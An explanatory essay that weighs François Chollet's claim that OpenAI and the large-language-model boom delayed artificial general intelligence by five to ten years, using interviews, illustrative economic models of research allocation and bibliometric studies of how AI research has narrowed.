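# The claim that large language models delayed artificial general intelligence

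## The claim and its background

In June 2024 the AI researcher François Chollet said that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by years. AGI means AI that can learn and do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and OpenAI's stated purpose is to build it. The company is best known for its large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text. Chollet thought these models and the boom that followed them had drawn the field away from the research needed to reach AGI.

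Chollet made the remark on 11 June to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet worked at Google then and had created Keras, a software library for building neural networks. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, were there to launch a prize of just over $1 million for progress on a set of puzzles that Chollet had designed and that LLMs did badly on. Both men therefore had a reason, especially that day, to want researchers to try approaches other than LLMs.

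### What Knoop and Chollet said

Knoop said that the puzzles needed new ideas, and that the field was becoming less likely to produce them because the leading companies had stopped explaining their work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 contained no technical detail, and Google's paper on Gemini left out how the company had got the model to take in much longer texts. Yet LLMs themselves depended on open sharing, which had produced the transformer, the 2017 network design on which most of them are based. Knoop saw the new secrecy as a bet that a few labs, each working alone, would make the next breakthrough before the wider research community did.

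Chollet agreed and went further. He said that four years earlier researchers had published all the state-of-the-art results, and that OpenAI then "single-handedly changed the game". He estimated that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years", for two reasons. It had caused a complete shutdown of publishing at the frontier, and it had set off a burst of hype in which LLMs "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and took all the new resources coming into AI. Chollet called LLMs "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI". In his judgement, progress was faster in 2015 or 2016, when something like a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because those people were exploring more directions.

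He did not explain how he arrived at the figure of five to ten years, and Patel did not ask. The conversation moved on to whether better prompting might help the latest models solve the puzzles. Both that figure and the "thousand times" seem to be loose expressions rather than calculated estimates.

The two causes, secrecy and the diversion of research into LLMs, are more substantial than the numbers. A person can believe that both did harm, but the arguments for one tend to weaken the other. If LLMs do not lead to AGI, secrecy about how to build them should delay AGI only a little. Secrecy does serious harm only if the hidden work matters for AGI after all, or if the habit spread from LLMs to the big labs' other work. Diversion, however, does more harm the less LLMs contribute to AGI.

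Chollet referred specifically to *new* resources. In this passage, he was complaining that the added money and people had all gone to one approach, not that other approaches had lost what they once had. Some of those new resources would presumably never have come into AI without ChatGPT, so anyone estimating the damage has to decide how to count them.

The prize was partly a response to AI research becoming less open. "If there's no sharing, there's no progress," Chollet said. To collect the money, entrants had to put their solution or a paper describing it into the public domain, and Knoop planned a pause between annual rounds so that everyone could catch up with the best methods.

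### Why Chollet calls LLMs an off-ramp

Building an LLM begins with pretraining, traditionally the largest stage. The network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, predicts each next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that pretraining's strength is that it uses so much data and nobody has to think hard about which data to choose. He described the text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

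Chollet argued that LLMs have skill but not intelligence. He described an LLM to Patel as a big "interpolative memory", which stores patterns and small reusable procedures. Given a question, it fetches a procedure that fits and fills in the new values. A larger model holds more procedures, so it is skilled at more tasks. Chollet agreed that this is useful and could automate a great many jobs, but he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, meaning how fast, and from how little data, a system can master a task it has not been prepared for. AGI in his strict sense is the ability to do this with any task. He argued that adding more skills will not produce AGI, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing.

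One of his examples was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. LLMs could manage shifts of three or five, Chollet said, because those are common on the internet, and failed when the shift was nine. A system in possession of the general rule would find nine no harder than three. (He was talking about the models of mid-2024.)

Patel's counterexample was that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after receiving a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt, which looks very much like learning something new on the spot. Chollet assumed that the model had found the required template in its training data. That may be right, but one could say the same about nearly any success by a system trained on most of the internet. To apply his distinction between skill and intelligence, Chollet needed a test on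 which memory would not help.

That test is ARC-AGI, his series of puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of small grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what a small child knows about objects, counting and symmetry. The third version, from 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, and measures how efficiently a player explores them and works out what to do.

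The distinction reflects a more technical contrast between two ways a machine can learn. Pretraining works by gradient descent. The model is in effect a very flexible curve, and learning means bending it to fit the data. For each parameter, the procedure calculates which way the error slopes and takes a small step downhill. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L the error on the training data, ∇L its slope and η the step size. Because the slope gives the direction of improvement, the procedure needs hardly any search and uses computing power efficiently. But it needs a lot of data, because the curve is reliable only where there are many examples close together. Chollet holds that it can generalise only locally, to cases near those in its training data.

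Chollet's preferred alternative is program search, also known as program synthesis, in which the learner tries combinations of basic operations until it finds a short program that reproduces the examples. One or two examples may be enough, since a short program that fits them will often fit the next case too. But the learner has no slope to show whether it is getting closer, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Chollet said researchers who used this method on ARC puzzles typically worked with 100 to 200 basic operations. With just 100, there are a million possible chains of three steps and ten billion of five. Chollet wants to combine program search with neural networks, which would guide the search, because each method is strong where the other is weak.

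In the interview, Chollet was less absolute than the word "off-ramp" suggests. He agreed that LLMs generalise to some degree, because a model with a fixed number of parameters has to compress what it learns into reusable pieces. When Patel suggested that the middle layers of a transformer might already be carrying out a kind of program search, Chollet answered "Possibly. Why not?" and asked why, in that case, LLMs could not do the puzzles. He also acknowledged that the best ARC score at the time came from a small LLM that Jack Cole had trained on millions of artificial puzzles and that kept adjusting its parameters during the test. Without that adjustment, Chollet said, such a model would score 1 or 2 per cent. Cole's result could mean that the adjustment mattered much more than the LLM, or that LLMs needed only a modest addition to start doing what Chollet said they could not.

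### Three claims of different strength

Chollet's remark packs together three claims, and they need quite different evidence:

1. LLMs cannot become AGI, however large anyone makes them.
2. The field is too narrow, with too many people working on variations of one idea.
3. The LLM boom caused a net delay, so that AGI will arrive years later than it otherwise would have.

Someone could be sure that LLMs will never become AGI and still think the boom brought AGI nearer, because it paid for chips and trained researchers that a better approach will use. Someone could also think the field is too narrow, which is a risk whether or not it has done any harm yet. A net delay is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that other approaches would have done well without the boom.

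Doubt that scaling will produce AGI is common among AI experts, or was until recently. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The post treats this as majority support for Chollet, which is correct as far as the limits of scaling are concerned. But a respondent could give that answer and still think LLMs an indispensable part of whatever comes next, and the answer has no bearing on whether LLMs delayed AGI.

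Richard Sutton objects to the LLM approach itself, not just to the idea that scaling it will be enough. He won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that LLMs mimic people and have no goal in the world, so their training doesn't define what the right thing to say is. He called this "starting in the wrong place". ("Dead end" is Patel's phrase for Sutton's view.) Patel suggested that imitation might give a system a sensible starting point for learning by experience. Sutton answered that this wasn't a bad plan in principle, but that in practice it had always turned out badly, because people get locked into the approach built on human knowledge and more scalable methods then overtake them.

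Lock-in of this kind is at least one way LLMs could slow a field down, though Sutton said he was speculating about its causes. He also complained that AI is "subject to bandwagons and fashions" and so loses track of the basic things. His view concerns both the limits of LLMs and the narrowness of research in the field. Sutton predicted that systems that learn from experience would eventually supersede LLMs, but one can accept this prediction without thinking that LLMs have delayed artificial general intelligence.

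Sutskever's wording is the closest to Chollet's. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced a subtitled moment from the November 2025 interview in which Sutskever said that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone then started to do the same thing. Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025. He attributed the change to companies' incentives, because adding data and computing power to a recipe known to work is a less risky way to spend money than telling researchers to come up with something.

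But Sutskever also called pretraining a big breakthrough, and he described what comes next as the age of research again, "just with big computers". On that view, the years of scaling produced something the next ideas can use, which is hard to reconcile with a large net delay. Like Chollet, Sutskever has a company whose prospects depend on ideas mattering more than scale. According to Kellogg, he argued that its $3 billion goes a long way because all of its computing power is for research, and that a really different idea may not need to be tested at the largest possible scale to show that it works. If so, the alternatives are held back more by a shortage of people willing to work on them than by a shortage of chips.

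### Chollet's position since 2024

Patel had asked in June 2024 whether LLMs would be on track for AGI if a model solved 80 per cent of the ARC puzzles within a year. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, so long as nobody had trained the model on material that tried to anticipate the test. He was sceptical that it would happen. Six months later OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained further by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, scored 75.7 per cent within the contest's spending limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. Chollet credited o3 with an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). He noted that scores had taken four years to rise from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o.

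Chollet's criticism later became more specific. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a workshop talk, Chollet (2025) wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". This objection applies to one stage of training and leaves open how far the later stages can go.

In March 2026 Chollet gave a long interview to the start-up investor Y Combinator, published as *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. Y Combinator had a stake in his work, since its *Ndea* page lists Ndea, the company that Chollet and Knoop founded in 2024 to build AGI by other means, in its Winter 2026 batch. According to a machine-written summary of the conversation, Summify's *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, Chollet predicted that AGI could arrive as early as 2030, around the time of the sixth or seventh version of his test. By the time of the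 interview, AI agents had saturated the second version as well. Chollet attributed this to training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and did not think it showed that the models had become more intelligent in his sense.

The summary is a weaker source than a transcript, but it describes a milder position on the main point than the one Chollet took in 2024. In it, Chollet accepts that LLMs are producing results and driving progress, but says they may be far from the best approach. The same money might have brought comparable breakthroughs if spent on older, neglected ideas such as genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by mutation and selection. If Chollet meant "comparable" literally, this is an argument for variety and doesn't imply that LLMs caused a delay, since the alternatives would have done only as well.

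The older, stronger version of the claim is still the one that circulates. The technology site TechRadar ran it as a quotation of the day on 3 October 2026 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). According to the headline, OpenAI set back progress "by five to 10 years". The headline omits the words "quite a few years, probably like", which Chollet said before the figure.

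The forecast that AGI will arrive around 2030 is compatible with the claim that OpenAI delayed it by five to ten years. If both are correct, AGI would have arrived between about 2020 and 2025 without OpenAI.

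## What a delay of five to ten years would require

The simple model below illustrates what would have to be true for Chollet's figure of five to ten years to be right. Neither Chollet nor the economists discussed later proposed it, and most of its numbers are made up to show which quantities matter.

AGI may need an idea that nobody has had yet, and work on LLMs may not supply it. Chollet's candidate was an architecture for deliberate reasoning. He told Patel that this was "the very hard and unobvious part" and that scaling up a model's memory was the easy part.

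Let r0 be the yearly rate of progress towards the missing idea without the LLM boom, and r1 the rate during the boom. If the boom lasts T years and the rate then returns to r0, researchers have to make up the lost ground at the old speed. The delay D is

D = T(1 − r1/r0)

A boom that halves the rate of work on the idea for four years delays AGI by two years. If the boom stops that work entirely, it delays AGI by the full four years, so the delay can never be longer than the boom.

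On this model, the field could not yet have lost five years, let alone ten, when Chollet gave his figure in June 2024. ChatGPT was then 18 months old and GPT-3 was four years old. By December 2026, GPT-3 is six and a half years old, so a loss of five years is arithmetically possible, but only if progress on the idea has run at less than a quarter of its old speed ever since 2020.

Chollet may have been including future years. A boom that halves the rate of progress causes a five-year delay if it lasts ten years, and a ten-year delay if it lasts twenty. A shorter boom could also cause a delay of this size if progress remained slower afterwards. Suppose the idea is 20 years of work away at the old rate, and the boom halves that rate for four years, leaving 18 years of work. If the rate then recovers to only 80 per cent of its old level, the remaining work takes 22.5 years and the total delay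 is 6.5 years.

Lasting damage of this kind is plausible, though hard to demonstrate. Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter about research on innovation, argues that a few technologies get an early lead, often by accident, and then benefit from rich-get-richer effects that persist. A generation of researchers trained only on LLMs would be an example of such an effect. But Clancy also notes that if only a small share of possible technologies are useful, leaving most of them unexplored may not matter much.

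### What the boom does to the other approaches

The ratio r1/r0 depends on how many people still work on alternatives and how productive they are:

r1/r0 = q(g·s1/s0)^λ

Here g is the size of the field with the boom divided by the size it would have been without it. The share of the field working on alternatives is s0 without the boom and s1 with it, so g·s1/s0 is the number of people working on alternatives with the boom divided by the number without it. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much adding researchers speeds up the work. Doubling the speed takes twice as many researchers at λ = 1 and four times as many at λ = 0.5. The fraction of efficiency that remains after losses from secrecy is q, so q = 0.7 means a loss of 30 per cent.

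The exponent λ comes from growth economics. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which technology A improves at the rate (1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ. I is research effort, θ is a constant, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same law to AI research and calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

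The delay formula doesn't need β. Integrating the law, as Tadepalli does, shows that reaching a fixed level of technology takes a fixed total of I^λ summed over the years, however steeply ideas get harder to find. That total is the "work" in the examples here.

If the boom has made the field ten times larger while the share working on alternatives has dropped from 50 to 10 per cent, twice as many people work on alternatives as would have done without the boom. With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.7, the ratio is 0.7 × √2, or about 0.99. Growth has almost offset both the diversion and the secrecy, so four years of boom cause a delay of about two weeks.

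If the share drops to 2 per cent instead, the number of people working on alternatives falls to 40 per cent of what it would have been. The ratio is then about 0.44, and four years of boom cause a delay of about 2.2 years. The size of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether one researcher in ten or one in fifty still works on alternatives, so it would be useful to measure these shares and to estimate how much secrecy slows progress.

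Chollet's remark that AI had a thousand times fewer people in 2015 or 2016 makes his claim of a delay harder to defend. With g = 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the share of the field's people working on alternatives would have to fall below about 0.1 per cent before progress on them fell below its old rate. If he replied that extra people add almost nothing, so that λ is close to zero, then moving people out of alternatives would barely slow progress on them either, and secrecy would be the only remaining cause of a delay.

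Much of the growth since 2015 came before ChatGPT, though, and the formula has no term for the number of directions people explore, which was Chollet's concern. It also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects to this assumption in the standard law because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the missing idea needs someone of Radford's ability, the loss depends on what a small number of people chose to work on, and it might not show up in a head count of the whole field.

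### No boom, or a more balanced one?

All these examples compare the actual boom with a history in which it never happened. Chollet's wording suggests comparing it with an equally large boom whose resources were spread more widely, since he complained that the new resources were going to LLMs "instead of everything else they could be going to". In this balanced boom, the field still grows tenfold, but half of it works on alternatives and companies continue to publish.

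The field is equally large in both histories, so its growth no longer affects the comparison. The ratio of the actual rate to the balanced one is q(s1/s0)^λ. With a 10 per cent share, this is 0.31, compared with 0.99 when the alternative was no boom. If the idea would take 20 years to reach at the old rate, it would take 6.3 years in a balanced boom and 20.2 in the actual one. The delay is about 14 years, using the same numbers that gave two weeks in the earlier comparison.

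The choice of λ affects this gap less than one might expect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 in its estimates of technological progress. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research and development that found fairly strong diminishing returns, with an average λ of around 0.2. The table gives the results in years for both values and for the 0.5 used in the examples.

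| λ | Delay against no boom after 4 years, 10% on alternatives | Delay against no boom after 4 years, 2% on alternatives | Gap against a balanced boom, 10% on alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.75 | −0.7 (a gain) | 2.6 | 13.4 |

The figures in the last column are so large partly because the imbalance never ends. If alternatives regained their half share after four years and the secrecy stopped, the 14-year delay would shrink to 2.7 years, because on this baseline, too, the delay cannot be longer than the imbalance. To get a delay of five years or more, Chollet has to compare against the balanced boom and also assume that the field stays lopsided for a long time.

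*Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, an essay in Technology's Stories, discusses a similar distinction that a scholar named Brown draws between "constrained counterfactuals", which concern causes, and "paths not taken", which concern what people ought to have done. Removing the boom to see what changes is a causal exercise. The balanced boom is closer to a path not taken, and a person can regret that it didn't happen without believing that it was ever likely. The essay adds that all history is ultimately normative, and that ignoring the alternatives amounts to endorsing the path taken.

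The natural objection to the balanced boom is that investors would not have provided the money without LLMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI raises a company's revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve the AI. The paper calls this effect "self-evidently already occurring" within individual firms. Program search had no product like ChatGPT to start such a loop. It would have been strange for investors to spend the same sums on ideas with nothing to sell, and anyone who blames OpenAI for the fact that they didn't has to explain who would have funded those ideas.

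A more modest comparison avoids the objection. Suppose LLMs bring in the money, the field grows tenfold and companies keep their secrets, but alternatives get 20 per cent of the researchers instead of 10. Researchers then find the idea after 14.3 years instead of 20.2, about six years sooner. That is within Chollet's range, and it requires only that companies and funders had been somewhat less focused on LLMs. It still assumes that the difference in shares would have lasted for more than a decade.

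### Why a market might neglect the alternatives

Economists have reasons to expect that kind of single-mindedness. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives an example with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, while two working on the same problem have a combined chance of 1/2. A researcher who joins a rival on the more valuable problem can expect half of 1/2 × 3, or 0.75, compared with 0.375 from working alone on the other, so both choose the more valuable one. Over two rounds, though, they would produce slightly more in total by splitting up at first (2.55 against 2.50), because the more valuable problem, if left unsolved in the first round, is still available in the second.

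Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that when there are many problems and researchers cannot switch between them, the best allocation would produce up to about 20 per cent more value than the market's. On the crude assumption that value translates directly into speed, that would be a delay of eight months over four years. They think the losses could be far larger once researchers can move from solved problems to open ones. They also mention secrecy as a reason why doubling the number of competitors does not double the speed of discovery, since rivals go through the same intermediate steps without seeing one another's results. Secrecy may therefore lower λ as well as q.

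Their model fixes the total number of researchers, so it models the balanced-boom comparison. They explain that with an unlimited supply of researchers, entry into one area would have no effect on the others. Likewise, the LLM boom took nothing from program search to the extent that it drew in people and money that would never have entered AI, but it did take researchers from program search where it hired people who would otherwise have worked on it.

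Acemoglu (2010), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, comes closer to Chollet's complaint. His example is the motor industry, which for decades put almost all its research into petrol vehicles even though people widely expected a large market for alternatives. If someone improves an electric car before that market exists, another inventor will probably surpass the improvement before it earns anything, so profit-seeking researchers work on whatever sells now. In the model's equilibrium, nobody works on the alternative, and if a switch to it is likely enough, a planner who spread research more widely would get faster growth.

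Acemoglu says it is difficult to know what the actual returns to different kinds of research were, and so whether the market had produced too little variety. In his model, the substitute never falls more than a fixed number of steps behind the technology in use, because improvements in one carry over to the other. If LLM research helps alternatives in a similar way, for example through better chips and software, neglecting them does less harm than the shares suggest.

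Crowding is not always a mistake. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that if researchers could switch areas at no cost and never duplicated one another's work, the best plan would be for everyone to work on the most valuable problem first and then move on together.

Research is hard to redirect even when it is heading the wrong way. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race towards easy but less valuable discoveries, and that a remedy has to account for inventions that someone could have made but did not. Ordinary patents and prizes do not account for them. Chollet and Knoop tried to get round the problem by offering a prize for the ARC puzzles.

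### Four conditions

The boom delayed AGI only if the answer to each of these four questions is yes. Someone who gave each yes a 70 per cent chance, and treated the answers as independent, would put the chance of any delay at 24 per cent. The chance of a delay of at least five years would be lower.

1. Does AGI need an idea that was missing when the boom began? Patel reported that friends who were optimistic about LLMs expected to add deliberate reasoning by fairly straightforward reinforcement learning. Chollet disagreed, but called it an empirical question. The record of reasoning models since then is the main evidence.

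2. Do LLMs fail to supply the idea? They could supply it directly, and Chollet's statement on o3, which Willison reproduced, is some evidence that they do. They could also matter by supplying everything else. Chollet told Patel that intelligence without an extensive memory to draw on "would not be that useful". If the field would have built that memory much later without the boom, AGI would have had to wait for it, even with the missing idea in hand.

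3. Did effort on the idea fall below the baseline? Against no boom, what counts is the absolute number of people and the amount of money behind alternatives, and both can rise while their share collapses. Against a balanced boom, a falling share is enough. Measured growth in funding bears on this, though some of that growth would have happened anyway, so it overstates g.

4. Would more effort have found the idea sooner? This is the condition that arguments about diversion most often take for granted. Erdil and colleagues warn that statistical tests often cannot rule out λ = 0, meaning that the data do not show measured research effort making any difference. One reason is that progress can come from outside. Their data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, show a jump in efficiency in 2020, when its developers brought in neural networks. Counting the people who work on chess programs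 would not have predicted it.

Finding new ideas can take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates of the returns to research come from years when computing power was also growing fast. Some gains credited to researchers may have been impossible without the extra chips. If the missing idea also depends on more computing power, a larger team might not have found it with the computers of 2018. If it can be tested with little computing power, as Sutskever thinks a really different idea might be, the shortage of researchers mattered more.

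## How researchers moved towards language models

If a shortage of researchers is delaying the missing idea, it matters where AI researchers have gone since language models became popular, and why. The large number working on LLMs does not prove that anyone made a mistake, since sensible people would also move in large numbers to a method that deserved it.

### Why a field crowds onto one method

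In 1990 the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide itself between rival methods of answering the same question. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten researchers can each use method A or method B. If n researchers use A, their probability of finding the answer in any given year is 0.8n/(n + 2). If n researchers use B, it is 0.4n/(n + 2). A is the better method, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

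If everyone uses A, the ten have a 67 per cent chance of success each year. If seven use A and three use B, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 71 per cent. Researchers who pick the method most likely to work will all choose A, so the group does slightly worse than it could. Kitcher argued that a desire for personal credit can correct this. With ten people on A, each has a 6.7 per cent chance of making the discovery, while someone who switches to B alone has a 13.3 per cent chance. People keep switching until seven or eight are left on A, which is about the best split.

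So ambition alone doesn't explain why researchers crowd onto one method. But the incentive to spread out disappears if the popular method also offers rewards that don't shrink as more people join, such as a good salary or a steady run of publishable results. Suppose these rewards are worth as much to a researcher as an extra 10 percentage points' chance of making the discovery. Staying on A with nine others is then worth 16.7 points, compared with 13.3 for working alone on B, so nobody leaves. Work on LLMs offers such rewards because a company that sells a model will pay for many small improvements to it.

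How much delay crowding causes depends on how good A really is. With these numbers, the average wait for the answer is 1.5 years if all ten use A and 1.4 years if they split seven to three, so crowding adds about five weeks. If everyone has overrated A and its true probability is only 0.2n/(n + 2), the average wait is six years with all ten on A and 2.8 years with the seven-three split. Chollet thinks that researchers have overrated LLMs as a route to AGI in this way.

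The rich-get-richer effects that Clancy describes can also make a popular method the better choice. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) reviews the economics. Developing a technology costs a lot at first and little afterwards, which favours whichever design gets ahead. Each new user gives other people a reason to learn the design, write software for it and build equipment that works with it. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which became hard to abandon whatever its merits.

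John Langford, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, writes in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that after the release of ChatGPT he concluded that a clever idea pursued by one person was likely to arrive "late and unconvincing". Other groups moved faster, and one person could not assemble a strong enough baseline, meaning an existing system for the new idea to beat. The more work a field puts into its leading method, the more work a new method needs to show any advantage, even if it would win with equal effort.

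Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that shared tools and standard tests built momentum behind LLMs and narrowed the search for alternatives. They assert that progress is faster when researchers explore a greater variety of solutions, but offer no measurements to support this. Yann LeCun, a co-author and pioneer of neural networks, has long argued for world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The group's preferred alternative to LLMs relies on self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it. They acknowledge that this method also fuelled the rise of the GPT models.

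Hardware can favour one approach before any of these effects begin. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that some ideas win a "hardware lottery" because they happen to suit the machines of their day. Klinger and colleagues give the example of neural networks. Researchers had introduced many of the key concepts by the 1980s, but nobody could use them at scale until the 2010s. Graphics processors, chips developed for video games, were an important part of what changed. The networks' success then attracted money for more data and chips.

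The transformer suits these chips especially well because it can process all the words of a training passage at once by multiplying large tables of numbers. Program search is harder to spread across such a chip because it runs many small programs that each do something different. Hooker's argument therefore gives Chollet a reason to think that LLMs lead partly by luck. It also weakens the case against OpenAI, since the hardware would have led researchers in the same direction without OpenAI's influence.

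Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their systems, also draw researchers towards language models. Chollet has observed that a benchmark becomes popular only when existing methods already make some progress on it. Few people can get a publishable result from a test on which every score is close to zero. His own puzzles fit this pattern. LLMs barely scored on them for years, and he and Knoop offered their prize to attract more people. Researchers who choose tests this way will mostly measure things their favourite method can nearly do, and they may be slow to notice what it can't do at all.

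### The evidence from seven million papers

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure the crowding. The researchers analysed 7.18 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and picked ten keywords for each, choosing words that were prominent in its abstract and uncommon in others. They then calculated how unevenly each year's papers were spread over the keywords.

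Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every keyword appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly everything. It stayed flat from 1990 until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. If a fifth of keywords were equally popular and the rest equally unpopular, a value of 0.26 would mean that the popular fifth got 46 per cent of the mentions, and 0.33 would mean that it got 53 per cent. Citations also became more concentrated, and their Gini rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

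This fits Chollet's recollection that researchers were exploring more directions in 2015 or 2016. But the break came in 2017, the year the transformer was published and five years before ChatGPT. Chollet dates the end of open publishing to about 2020 or later, so secrecy can't have started the narrowing. Open publication probably encouraged it, since Google's researchers had described the transformer publicly and anyone could copy it.

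AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 per cent to over 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025. Because the keyword calculation covers all of computer science, this growth alone could have made keywords more concentrated, even if research within AI remained as varied as before.

Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. They labelled each author as AI, systems or theory for every year in which the person published, based on the field of most of the person's papers that year. They counted a move whenever the label changed. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81 per cent were into AI.

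That is less dramatic than it sounds, because with three fields, up to half of all moves could end in AI even if as many people left it as joined it. Anything above half does mean a net gain, in this case of at least 70,000 moves. The true gain is larger if many of the other moves were between systems and theory. But the count goes back to 1990, so it includes people who changed field long before LLMs existed. It also treats small changes as moves. A researcher who published one paper on databases one year and one on neural networks the next would be counted as changing field, and counted again on going back.

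Lu and colleagues describe the people who moved into AI as mid-career and moderately established. In their statistical model, researchers were most likely to move at age 31.8 and when their earlier output was higher than that of about 82% of their peers. They say early-career researchers stay where they trained and late-career researchers do not retrain.

The details don't quite support this portrait. The model defines age as the number of years since a person's first paper, so someone who began publishing at 25 would be most likely to move at about 57. When Lu and colleagues measured standing by citations instead of papers, the estimated likelihood of moving kept rising up to the most-cited researchers. These traits predict individual moves only weakly. Still, if AI did attract people who had already done well elsewhere, the loss to other fields may be greater than the number of people who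 moved would suggest.

### Whether breakthroughs use up ideas

The paper's central argument is that each breakthrough attracts so much attention that it depletes the variety of ideas researchers could combine into the next one. To test this, Lu and colleagues treated each noun in the papers they studied as an idea. They counted an idea as born when at least ten papers used the noun in each of two successive years, and as dead after three years of failing to meet that standard.

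The share of newborn ideas jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer in 2017. It decayed after both jumps. Each time, the total stock of living ideas followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling and then fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the transformer. The stock has also begun to bend downwards in the LLM period, apparently before reaching its new ceiling. If that holds up, it is the result most favourable to Chollet, but Lu and colleagues say that the years since 2022 are too few for a definitive claim.

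The evidence for the earlier cycles is also fairly weak. Each curve has six adjustable parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 provides at most six yearly observations, so the curve could fit almost any history. A threshold of ten papers is easier to reach in a year with more papers, so growth in publishing by itself produces newborn ideas. Counting nouns is also a poor way to measure progress towards AGI, because program search could advance for years without introducing a new noun, while a fashionable product name might count as a new idea.

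Taken at face value, some of the results fit poorly with Chollet's argument. After each breakthrough, AI gained more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than the rest of computer science, and its lead in new ideas widened each time. The rate of new ideas fell below its pre-2012 level only in the other fields.

Lu and colleagues found the same rise and decline in structural biology, first after an advance in electron microscopy and then after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold produced a smaller burst of new ideas than the advance in microscopy had, but it revived many ideas that had almost gone dormant. New ideas in structural biology have been increasing again since 2024. Lu and colleagues aren't sure why, but they speculate that LLMs are responsible. If they are right, a breakthrough that concentrates attention in one field may restore variety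 in another.

The influx of newcomers may also have made unconventional work harder to recognise. In 73,089 peer reviews, reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5 between 2017 and 2025. Confidence also fell at conferences outside AI. Lu and colleagues suggest that many reviewers are new to the subject, and that others receive papers full of AI methods they don't know well. The figures for the years before 2021 come from a single conference.

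Lu and colleagues also simulated a policy, adopted by several large conferences, that requires people who submit more papers to review more. Among 100 simulated scientists, the five most prolific came to dominate the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. This is not surprising, because the simulated reviewers were set to weigh taste far more heavily than quality, and Lu and colleagues present the result only as an illustration. It shows how, if real reviewers are similarly biased, the policy could keep an approach dominant without anyone intending it.

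### Movement within AI

Chollet's complaint is about people who moved from other kinds of AI to LLMs, a shift that Lu and colleagues did not measure. Their AI category includes reinforcement learning, planning, formal logic, and even research on QR codes. It also includes evolutionary algorithms, among them the genetic algorithms that Chollet considers neglected. A researcher who switched from genetic algorithms to LLMs would therefore not count as having moved, though one who switched from databases to genetic algorithms would count as having moved into AI. Some work close to program search may fall outside the category, since the classification puts "Logic, programming, and type systems" under theory.

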